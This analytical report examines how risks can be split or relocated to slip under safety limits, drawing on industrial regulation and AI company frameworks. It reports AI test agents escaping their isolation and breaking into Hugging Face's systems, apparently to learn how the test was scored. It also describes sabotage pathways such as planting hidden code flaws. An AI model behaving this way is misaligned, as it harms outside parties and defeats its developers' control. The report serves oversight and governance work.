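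Dividing the stock into more entries doesn't change the result. If the operator stored the chlorine in three tanks of 2 tonnes and listed each separately, each fraction would be 0.2 and the total would still be 0.6. The rule also doesn't require an estimate of the probability of an accident, although it depends on whether the thresholds reflect the relative danger of each substance. The same arithmetic could in principle combine different kinds of threat from an AI system.

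Under the directive, operators calculate separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. A site with 0.18 tonnes of phosgene, a toxic gas with a lower threshold of 0.3 tonnes, and 30 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas would have a fraction of 0.6 for each. Phosgene counts towards the health sum and petroleum gas towards the physical one, so neither sum reaches 1. Separating them makes some sense because fumes and explosions harm people in different ways and need different precautions. But the sums don't account for the possibility that an explosion could burst the phosgene tank.

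The directive also lets an operator ignore a substance if the site holds no more than 2% of its threshold and stores it where it couldn't start a major accident elsewhere on the site. The storage condition makes this safer than a simple cut-off. Even so, sixty toxic substances at 2% each would add up to 1.2, and none would count if they all met it.

Moving stock to another site is a more obvious way around the rule, because the sum covers only one establishment, meaning the whole area under one operator's control. If two neighbouring companies each held half the chlorine and half the ammonia, each would have a sum of 0.6 and neither would reach the lower tier. The directive requires authorities to look for groups of sites where an accident at one could cause or worsen an accident at another. But authorities start with sites that have already reached a tier, so they would miss these two.

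### Nuclear plants keep a running total

US nuclear regulators worry about risk being split across changes made over time. Plant owners regularly ask to change the terms of their licences, for example to test a pump less often, and many of these changes slightly increase the risk. The 2018 edition of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how to judge such requests. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that severely damages the reactor's core.

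| Increase in core damage frequency per year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Very small: the Commission will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Small: the Commission will consider it if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| More than 10⁻⁵ | The Commission will not normally consider it |

The guide has corresponding figures, ten times lower, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave.

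If changes are judged one at a time, a long series of them could pass and still make a plant much more dangerous. Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its owner makes changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷. Every change is very small, but the 56th raises the frequency above 10⁻⁴. An owner could also split a single change that adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which the Commission would not normally consider, into two that each add 7.5 × 10⁻⁶.

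The guide therefore calls for the owner and the Commission to track the cumulative effect of changes, including very small ones. Ideally, the risk model that supports a new request includes all the earlier changes. This also helps catch interactions, since testing one pump less often adds more risk if the owner has already relaxed the tests on its backup. The hypothetical AI developer that allowed each release to add as much as 0.1 points of risk kept no record of the cumulative effect.

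Merging changes can also hide a risk. An owner may combine several related changes in one request so that improvements offset increases in risk. Under the guide, this is acceptable in principle, but reviewers should also look at each change individually, because an owner shouldn't use many small improvements to justify one large new source of risk.

The figures are guidelines, and the guide warns against applying them mechanically. For the smallest changes, tracking shows the total growing but doesn't automatically stop the growth. The system also depends on a detailed model of the whole plant, which owners have built and revised over decades. Without a similar model, the risks added to a running total would only be guesses.

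### Airliners assume a number of failures

Regulators of large airliners decided how many risks there were likely to be and gave each one a share of the total allowed risk, rather than adding them all up. The limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for a catastrophic failure comes from this calculation.

AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the certification rule, describes how regulators derived the limit for each failure condition. Historically, operational and airframe causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators thought new designs should do no worse, so they set a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. But nobody could check a design against that target until they had analysed every system and added the results. The regulators therefore assumed,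 "arbitrarily" in the guidance's word, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

This lets separate teams work on the brakes and the flight controls without waiting for each other. It also follows the principle that a narrower limit should be stricter, since each condition gets a hundredth of the total. But the limit doesn't change if there turn out to be more or fewer than 100 conditions. With 300 conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the target. With 1,000, it would be 10⁻⁶, equal to the old rate of serious accidents from all those causes. The total may still be acceptable, because many conditions are probably well below the limit.

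The assumed number of catastrophic conditions differs between kinds of aircraft. US guidance for small single-engine aeroplanes starts from a higher historical accident rate and a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour for system failures. It assumes only ten such conditions because these aircraft are simpler, so it allows 10⁻⁶ per hour for each. A manufacturer that added complicated electronics to such an aeroplane could easily exceed ten.

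Two other features make splitting harder. The guidance defines a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and an analyst has to combine all the failures that could cause that effect. Loss of all flight control is therefore one condition, whether the cause is electrical or hydraulic. The analyst still has some freedom, because the same failure can have different effects during take-off and in level flight. The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable. As with the conditional limit for rockets, dividing the probability doesn't make this requirement easier to meet.

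### Cars warn against too much detail

Car makers face a version of the risk-matrix problem. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each hazard by its severity, its exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters), and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine a safety class from A to D, with the strictest requirements for D.

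Analysts rate exposure for particular driving situations, such as driving fast on a wet road. Exposure is in the highest class if a car spends more than 10% of its operating time in the situation, one class lower if it spends between 1% and 10%, and lower still if it spends less than 1%.

Suppose a steering fault could kill people on wet roads, drivers could hardly ever avoid the crash, and cars spend 12% of their time on wet roads. The hazard gets class D. An analyst then divides the situation into wet motorways by day, wet motorways at night, other wet roads by day and other wet roads at night, each with 3% of driving time. All four now get class C. If the analyst divides them further by traffic, bends and temperature, into 24 situations with 0.5% each, they all get class B, even though the car and the fault haven't changed.

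ISO 26262 requires analysts to make sure that the level of detail in their list of situations doesn't inappropriately lower the safety class, and it suggests combining similar situations. It also recognises that more detail can make the ratings more accurate. For example, a driver can often recover from a steering fault at walking pace but not at motorway speed, so it is more accurate to rate the two separately.

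The warning leaves analysts to judge which situations are similar and which reductions are inappropriate. They can check whether the new situations differ in severity or in how easily people can avoid the harm. If daylight makes no difference to either, separating day from night only lowers the exposure rating.

The same standard also allows a division that does reduce risk. A designer can meet a class D requirement with two components that each meet class B, if either one can keep the car safe alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Both would have to fail at once, so their failure probabilities multiply. Dividing wet roads into day and night adds no protection, because a single steering fault could still cause a crash in either.

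### Workplaces and shared exposure

An employer can divide a risk among people without changing the list of hazards. The British Health and Safety Executive's Research Report 151, *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* (2003), warns against dividing the time spent on a dangerous activity among several workers so that each one's risk looks low. It calls this "salami slicing".

The Executive has generally treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most a worker should face. Suppose a worker who cleans a machine all year has a 1 in 250 chance of being killed by it. If five people share the work equally, each has a 1 in 1,250 chance, which is below the limit. But the chance that the machine kills somebody during the year is still about 1 in 250, and it could be higher because each worker gets less practice.

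Sharing exposure among workers can be good practice for other kinds of harm. Vibrating tools do more damage to someone who uses them for many hours, so shorter shifts can prevent injuries. Sharing a fatal risk may also be fairer than giving it all to one person, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of deaths if every hour of work is equally dangerous.

Research Report 151 lists two related mistakes. One is assessing a single activity when the same worker may do several dangerous jobs that are each below the limit. The other is assessing the risk to individuals when the decision should depend on the risk to everyone affected. An assessor therefore has to add up the risk across all of a worker's activities, and also across all the workers involved in each activity.

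British law also requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when they are below the limit. This makes slicing less useful, but an employer could misapply this test by slicing the risk here too. Suppose a guard for the machine would cost £5,000 a year and remove the danger, and the employer values preventing a death at £2 million. Removing a 1 in 250 yearly risk of a death is then worth £8,000 a year, which justifies the guard. If the employer compares the guard with the risk to one worker at a time, the benefit appears to be only £1,600 a year, and the employer doesn't install it.

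## Do current AI frameworks and laws leave room for splitting?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) calls for AI developers to judge their total risk as well as each risk on their list. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But it lets them choose how to combine their risks and how much total risk to accept. Company frameworks leave similar gaps, and California's law treats the harm from each incident separately.

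### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that applies to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs has to assess four "systemic" (large-scale) risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation (distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers). It also has to look for other systemic risks. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and usually sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do.

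The fixed list makes splitting and relocation harder. A signatory could use three separate scenarios for biological attacks by novices, trained biologists and states, but it would still have to estimate CBRN risk as a whole. The three passing rows of the running example should therefore be combined into 0.24% again. The signatory would also struggle to move attacks by private individuals into "user misconduct", because the Code's definition of CBRN risk includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and makes no exception for individuals.

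The chapter also treats a model as all the versions that together create its risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few safeguards. This makes it harder to split a risk by version, though separately trained models would normally get separate assessments.

Companies have much more freedom in writing scenarios. Measure 2.2 asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment, so a company could defend writing one scenario or 24. Writing many scenarios does no harm if the company combines them before deciding whether to accept the risk. But the chapter doesn't prescribe a way to combine them, and it lets companies give estimates in words. If a company describes 24 scenarios and concludes that the risk is "moderate", readers can't tell from the rating alone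 whether the company added up the risks, took the worst one or formed a general impression.

### What does "overall" risk mean?

Measure 4.1 requires a company to justify why both each identified risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must include a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or failing safeguards.

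The chapter doesn't define overall risk any further. Suppose a signatory has lowered CBRN risk to 0.09% with better safeguards, while cyberattack and loss of control are still at 0.08% and 0.09%. Each is below the company's limit of 0.1%, but they add up to 0.26%. If harmful manipulation adds another 0.09%, the total is 0.35%. The company has to argue that this is acceptable, but the Code sets no limit on the total and doesn't require the company to set one in advance. The Code also doesn't specify whether to add the risks, how to count an event that belongs in two categories, or whether the total should include an allowance for risks that nobody identified.

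METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, notes that the Code requires some process for judging aggregate risk but doesn't prescribe one. The template points to three examples:

- an overall ceiling, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure
- a list of severe outcomes to avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure
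- a policy for measuring overall risk, for instance by multiplying a risk's likelihood by its impact

The first example would defeat a split by attacker or method, because every route to infrastructure damage would count towards the same 10% ceiling. But it covers only one kind of harm, and a company with ten such ceilings would still need a way to judge them together. The multiplication in the third example can't do this, because it only gives the size of a single risk.

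A company might argue that its overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is. The chapter doesn't expressly rule this out. However, signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and an argument that works however many risks there are serves that purpose badly. The AI Office, the Commission body that receives the companies' reports, could settle the question by issuing guidance or rejecting a weak justification. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models began only in August 2026. When the Code came out, the chairs of the drafting group warned that the office needed many more qualified staff and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

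### How company frameworks treat total risk

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework uses the Code's four categories. Anthropic divides risk differently in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind its risk reports. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page with dated notes on every version of that policy.

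| | EU Code | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a threshold apply to? | Each systemic risk | Each risk category, with no published tiers for manipulation | Each threat category |
| Does anyone judge total risk? | The company must justify it, by a method it chooses | The company reviews each category, with no published rule for the total | The company makes an overall judgment of risks and benefits |
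| Who sets the categories? | The Code sets four and the company adds others | The company, following the Code's four | The company |
| Must the company explain changes? | Yes, in a changelog | Yes, for material changes, within 30 days | It publishes dated notes and a changelog |

When OpenAI decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, it reviews the tiers for each category and adds safety margins. It also commits to "holistic judgment", but this refers to deciding whether a model has reached a particular threshold. The document is a public summary of a longer framework sent to the AI Office, so the full version may contain a rule for total risk.

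A category can also be wider than its thresholds. OpenAI's CBRN category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but the thresholds in its upper two tiers mention only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and material that is very hard to get, and that nobody can fully study this risk outside a classified setting. METR excludes nuclear weapons from its template for a similar reason, and radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people. These are reasonable grounds for concentrating on biology, but a report that a model is below the top CBRN tier would reveal little about nuclear risk, even though the category's name includes it.

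Google DeepMind and Meta also chose their own risk areas. Google DeepMind's capability thresholds and Meta's scenario thresholds don't limit total risk by themselves, because a model could come close to many of them without reaching any.

### How Anthropic's risk reports reach a verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the risk from all the company's activities together, including models that only its own staff use, so Anthropic can't gain anything in this report by splitting a risk between models. It assesses both the risk that Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

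The report gives a separate rating to each of four categories:

| Category | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

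Sabotage has eight pathways, including planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models and influencing government decisions. A ninth heading, "other pathways", covers any others. The eight pathways share one rating, so listing more of them doesn't give each its own risk threshold.

The four categories have no combined rating. The executive summary concludes that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models" and that Anthropic's work therefore passes a cost-benefit test for society. This conclusion rests on judgment rather than on adding up the risks. The section "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination" takes up less than a page of a report that runs to more than a hundred. It may still reflect careful thought, but it gives outsiders little to check.

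Adding up the risks from each category would be difficult even if each had a number, because the categories overlap. The report treats sabotage as serious partly because it could make other catastrophes more likely, and gives a 50% increase as an example. If automated research carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and sabotage raised that risk by half, the extra 0.05 percentage points could be counted under automated research, sabotage, both or neither.

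A second Anthropic report, published in August, explicitly combines the risks from sabotage and other misaligned behaviour. It expresses the total expected harm as the sum of three parts: misalignment that arises naturally and works through the eight pathways, misalignment that arises naturally and works some other way, and misalignment that someone deliberately engineers. This is the right structure, because the parts are alternatives and the second allows for pathways nobody listed. But the report mostly fills in the formula with words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so the total may be low or something worse, depending on what "low" means.

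Readers disagree on how many threat models the August report has. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, counts four. *Anthropic Risk Report*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, lists three: autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The difference is probably whether novel and known weapons count as one threat or two. How they are counted doesn't affect the risk, but a rule that gave each threat model its own limit would allow more risk with four threat models than with three.

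According to rud.is, two ratings worsened between the reports, though neither rose above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low", and the rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. If two of four risks have increased, the total has probably increased too. The February conclusion that risks are low for each threat model would still hold for these two, however. Such a conclusion can stay the same as risks grow, as long as each one remains in the "low" band.

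METR's reviews of Anthropic's work have also covered one threat at a time. METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR (2026) was more critical of the February report's section on automated research and concluded that it didn't adequately support its verdict. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

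The second objection is about where Anthropic drew the boundary. If the assessment covers only full automation of research, a model that makes researchers three times as fast can pass, and the risk it creates may not appear under any other heading. This is closer to omission than to splitting, but like splitting, it makes a risk look smaller because of how the threat is described.

### Documented changes of category

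In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. This is the clearest public example of a developer moving a risk off its main list. Before the change, the company had said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high rating for persuasion could have stopped a release. Under the new framework, OpenAI kept other controls, but persuasion no longer had a threshold that could block a model, so in that respect the change was relocation, whatever the reason for it.

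OpenAI did give reasons. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the aim as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests that an ability now has to meet before OpenAI treats it as relevant. The danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's 2026 framework also argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible, because the harm from a propaganda campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how many people it reaches.

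A risk has to pass all five tests, so a severe danger could drop off the list only because nobody has found a good way to measure it. It would then get less scrutiny just when people know least about it. Fortune reported that experts disagreed about the revision as a whole. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it and for describing its risk categories more clearly, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

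OpenAI once had a threshold for manipulation, then took manipulation off its list of risks. In May 2026 it put manipulation back on a list, because it is one of the EU Code's four compulsory risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has published no tiers for it. The Code requires measurable tiers for the compulsory risks and allows other criteria only for risks that a company identifies itself. OpenAI may have set tiers for manipulation in the unpublished version. Such tiers are hard to write, and METR's template leaves the one for manipulation blank for companies to fill in.

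Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often, and its notes show several kinds of change:

- **Dividing a threshold.** In March 2025, Anthropic separated its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of entry-level researchers, and the second if it can dramatically speed up AI progress.
- **Adding a threshold.** The same update added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.
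- **Narrowing what a safeguard must withstand.** In May 2025, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.
- **Clarifying a definition.** In April 2026, it explained that its research threshold refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and not to doubling researchers' productivity.

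The first change probably isn't splitting, although it sounds the most like it. One level is higher than the other, and a model that exceeds the lower one still triggers safeguards. Splitting would give the two abilities separate thresholds and let a model pass by falling slightly short of each. The change could still have weakened the policy if the lower level required weaker safeguards than the old undivided threshold did, so a reviewer would have to compare the safeguards as well as the headings.

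The change to the security standard is closer to relocation. The standard no longer required protection against a sophisticated employee who wanted to steal a model, though such an employee was as dangerous as before. Anthropic called the change a minor revision and recorded it in a changelog. Whether it mattered in practice depends on what other protection the company had against insiders.

The April 2026 clarification could matter too, although Anthropic said that it didn't significantly change the policy. Progress also depends on computing power, so a model could double researchers' productivity without doubling the rate of progress. Anyone who had taken the threshold to mean doubled productivity, rather than doubled progress, would now expect a model to reach it later.

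In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic had previously treated all CBRN weapons as one area, but the February report has two categories for chemical and biological weapons and none for nuclear or radiological ones. It also has no separate category for cyberattacks by human users. Anthropic says in the report that it considers other risks important too and addresses further legal requirements in separate documents.

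Anthropic has also responded to an unclear boundary by doing more than its policy required. Under the earlier policy, if a model reached the first AI research threshold, the company needed a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and was more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway. When a company does this, it matters much less whether a model is judged to have reached the threshold.

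None of these changes is a documented case of an AI developer deliberately splitting or moving a threat to get under a limit. The companies announced the changes publicly, and each has a plausible explanation. This is only weak evidence that deliberate splitting doesn't happen, because outsiders see the final list and the official reason for a change but rarely the alternatives the company rejected.

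### Is an escaped AI agent a cyber risk or a loss of control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported the following month, in its *Brief independent investigation*, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

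Two of OpenAI's categories, cyber risk and loss of control, could cover this event. Its framework describes cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating the search for security holes. It describes loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, including when a model evades its developer's controls. The agents' intrusion into another company's systems looks like a cyberattack. It also looks like a loss of control, because no human attacker had asked for it and the agents had gone beyond the test their developer set.

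The choice of category affects which safeguards seem relevant. OpenAI could reduce cyber misuse by checking customers and filtering their requests, but the agents here were working inside the company's own test, where only better isolation and monitoring would have helped. If the company recorded the event only as cyber risk, it might strengthen the wrong defences, while recording it only as loss of control might lead its cyber team to underestimate what the models can do to a real target.

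The thresholds also differ in how settled they are. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds that it uses for decisions, but most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", meaning that they may change substantially. An event counted only as loss of control would therefore be held to a less settled threshold. Recording the event in both categories would avoid having to choose, as long as someone removes the duplicate before estimating the total.

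The EU Code's rules for reporting incidents mostly avoid the splitting problem, because the deadlines depend on what happened, not on its risk category. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and the same deadline covers cyberattacks and models that copy themselves out of secure storage. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

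### Harms counted one incident at a time

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework reflects the law's definition when it refers to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The law also counts serious injuries.

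Like any definition that counts only large events, this one can leave out small harms that add up to a large total, though here legislators set the threshold, not the developer. If AI helped criminals commit a million frauds worth $2,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to $1 billion.

A lot depends on what counts as one incident. One scenario in METR's template is a ransomware campaign in which an AI system coordinates simultaneous attacks on many organisations. Suppose such a campaign hits 300 hospitals and costs each $5 million. The total damage of $1.5 billion is catastrophic under the law if the campaign counts as one incident, but not if it counts as 300. A common plan is a good reason to count the attacks together, much as courts look for a common promoter behind neighbouring building projects. The case for doing so is weaker if 300 unconnected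 criminals use the same model in the same week, although the hospitals lose just as much.

The word "material" also leaves room for splitting. The law covers foreseeable and material risks, so a developer could divide biological misuse into many narrow scenarios and decide that none is material by itself. Asking whether the model as a whole creates a material risk would avoid this and seems closer to the law's purpose.

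The single-incident test is defensible because SB 53 is about catastrophes, and other laws already deal with fraud and ordinary computer crime. If the definition added up every small harm connected to a popular AI system, it would soon cover every popular system, and the law would no longer concentrate on the worst events. The test therefore makes sense for deciding which companies' plans need special attention to disaster, but it is a poor measure of the total harm a model could do. OpenAI's definition is slightly wider, because it covers risks of severe harm "including" those from a single incident.

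The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 referred to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, without requiring that the harm come from a single incident. That left more room to add up related harms. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to California's law, so it will probably raise the same question about what counts as one incident.

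The EU Code doesn't depend on counting incidents in this way. Systemic risk under the Code includes significant effects on the European market that can spread at scale, and its definition of manipulation covers influence on large populations, where the harm to each person may be small. Companies must also report patterns they find in monitoring, such as data on near misses, if these seem connected to a serious incident. A regulator could use those patterns to notice many small events with a common cause.

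### Who has to check the categories?

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside experts and to publish its reasons when it materially changes its framework, but it doesn't require an independent audit of the developer's risk categories. The requirement to publish reasons helps against relocation, because a company would have to explain publicly why it had moved a risk. It helps less against splitting within a category, since a company might divide one scenario into four in its working papers without changing the framework.

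The EU Code goes further. Companies generally have to bring in independent evaluators to test their models, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to or safer than one they have already assessed. They must also give the AI Office access to their framework and model reports, unredacted except where national security laws require it. But testing a model's abilities is different from checking how a company divided its risks, and an evaluator who tests only for biological risk could never see the cyber results. The company itself reviews whether its framework is adequate, at least once a year. That makes the AI Office the outside body best placed to check whether the risks are acceptable when taken together.

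Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and recommended that it request one next time.

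## How can a reviewer detect splitting or relocation?

To detect a split risk, a reviewer has to regroup the figures in the finished list of threats, compare the list with earlier versions and look for threats it leaves out. The finished list alone isn't enough, because every figure on it may be correct even if someone has split a risk. Most of these checks require no new tests of the AI model.

The five-row list from the running example shows how each check works. Biological misuse is listed at 0.06% for novices, 0.09% for trained biologists and 0.09% for states. Cyberattack is listed at 0.08% and loss of control at 0.09%. Every row is below the 0.1% limit.

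### Recombining the rows

The quickest check is to add up the rows that share a capability, a safeguard or a final harm, and compare the sum with the limit. All three biological rows depend on what the model knows about growing and releasing pathogens, and together they add up to 0.24%, more than twice the limit. If the developer relies on one request filter to stop novices, trained biologists and cybercriminals, the rows that depend on that filter add up to 0.23%. To group by harm, the reviewer has to examine the scenarios within each row. Suppose scenarios that kill thousands of people account for 0.02 percentage points of the cyber row and 0.03 of the loss of control row. Adding these to the biological rows gives a 0.29% risk of mass death.

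However, a reviewer who merges rows freely can make almost any list fail. Even the two smallest rows here, novices and cyberattack, add up to 0.14%, so merging any two rows exceeds the 0.1% limit. Cyberattack and loss of control add up to 0.17%, but the developer's original list already separated them, and the limit never covered both. The reviewer therefore needs a reason for each merger that doesn't depend on the figures. A particularly good reason is that the developer used to treat the rows as a single threat with a single limit. Without such a history, a merged total above the limit is only a reason to ask how the developer chose its limits.

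Economists have automated a similar check for public spending. Colombian government buyers must use a more complicated auction when they expect a contract to cost more than a threshold. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, searched about 120,000 contracts for ones that might be parts of a single purchase. They grouped contracts of the same type if the same buyer offered them within seven days, their durations differed by less than seven days, and their estimated values were within 30% of each other. They call this method "naive" because it misses purchases that officials divide into unequal parts or spread over the year.

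Similar size would be a poor clue for threats too, and what the rows describe is a better guide. The novices' row is a third smaller than the other two biological rows, so a 30% rule could leave it out of the group.

### Asking someone else to divide the risk

Recombining rows still relies on the developer's boundaries. For a more independent check, the reviewer can give two outsiders the scenarios behind the list, without the estimates, and ask each to divide them however seems natural. The reviewer then applies the developer's estimates to each new division and checks whether the verdict changes, to test whether the original division was harmless.

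| Basis of the division | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, across all fields | Private attackers 0.20%, states 0.12%, no human attacker 0.09% | Two of three fail |
| Method | Known pathogens 0.15%, new pathogens 0.09%, cyberattacks on infrastructure 0.05%, other cyberattacks 0.03%, loss of control 0.09% | One of five fails |

Both alternatives total 0.41%, the same as the developer's list. The division by attacker assumes that states account for 0.03 percentage points of the cyber risk and private attackers for the other 0.05.

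The division by method is stronger evidence because it has five entries, the same number as the developer's list. With a total of 0.41%, any list of four or fewer entries must fail, since its average entry would be above 0.1%. The failure of a three-entry alternative therefore shows only that the total is large. If a five-entry alternative fails, the developer's list passes partly because of where its boundaries are. Five is also the smallest number of entries that could pass with this total, which may be a coincidence but is worth asking about.

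Regrouping the existing estimates is better than asking the outsiders for new ones. People tend to give higher totals when a list is more detailed, so new estimates could change the verdict even if the boundaries made no difference. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* describes a similar step called "focused aggregation", in which assessors regroup the scenarios they have rated so that readers with different concerns can see the combined ratings relevant to them. Regrouping works only if the developer has estimated each scenario separately. If it has estimated whole rows, someone must first divide those figures among the scenarios, and the reviewer should check how they did it.

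### Tracing what the rows depend on

Five passing rows may all depend on the same safeguard or test, so they may provide less reassurance than five independent results would. To check, the reviewer can list the tests, safeguards and assumptions behind each row and look for any that appear more than once.

Suppose the figures in the rows for novices, trained biologists and cyberattack are all based on the assumption that a filter stops two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Testers then find a way of phrasing requests that reduces this to one third. Twice as many attacks now get through, so all three figures double. The other two stay the same, because states use a stolen copy of the model without the filter, and the filter doesn't protect against loss of control.

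| Threat model | Reported risk | Risk if the filter stops one third |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse by novices | 0.06% (passes) | 0.12% (fails) |
| Biological misuse by trained biologists | 0.09% (passes) | 0.18% (fails) |
| Biological misuse by states | 0.09% (passes) | 0.09% (passes) |
| Cyberattack | 0.08% (passes) | 0.16% (fails) |
| Loss of control | 0.09% (passes) | 0.09% (passes) |
| Sum of the rows | 0.41% | 0.64% |

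The reviewer should also ask whether the reported figures allow for the filter failing. Suppose the 0.09% risk from trained biologists was calculated as if the filter works as tested, but there is a 10% chance that it is useless, which would triple the risk to 0.27%. The row for trained biologists should then be 0.9 × 0.09% + 0.1 × 0.27% = 0.108%, which exceeds the threshold even before it is added to another row.

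A shared test can cause the same problem. A model may be able to do something that testers fail to get it to do, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* says it is likely that testers usually miss some of a model's abilities. If the developer used a single biology test for all three biological rows and that test was poorly designed, all three estimates could be too low.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) look at how the whole safety argument for an AI system fits together, and want developers to make the links between its parts traceable. For example, doctors using a system that recommends treatment for sepsis need to know that it won't unnecessarily recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. That depends on whether the engineers penalised such recommendations during training, so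 the clinical and technical claims have to be checked together. The paper is about connecting technical safety with ethics and social context, and isn't aimed at splitting. But a developer that recorded these links would already have done much of the tracing that a reviewer would otherwise have to do.

### Comparing the list with earlier versions

Relocation can escape all of these checks. Suppose the developer has moved attacks by novices and trained biologists to "user misconduct", as in the earlier example, so that biological misuse covers only states. The reviewer has no other biological rows to recombine, and outsiders who see only the remaining scenarios won't know that any are missing. But a reviewer who has the previous list can see that 0.15 points are gone.

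The reviewer should record every category that the developer has added, removed, narrowed or renamed, with the date and the stated reason. For each risk that has left a category, the reviewer should ask where the developer now counts it and what limit applies there. The reviewer can also reconcile the old and new totals. Here the total has fallen from 0.41% to 0.26%, and the developer has to account for the missing 0.15 percentage points. A better safeguard could have reduced the risk, or new evidence could justify a lower estimate. Moving attacks to another heading lowers the reported total without making the attacks less likely.

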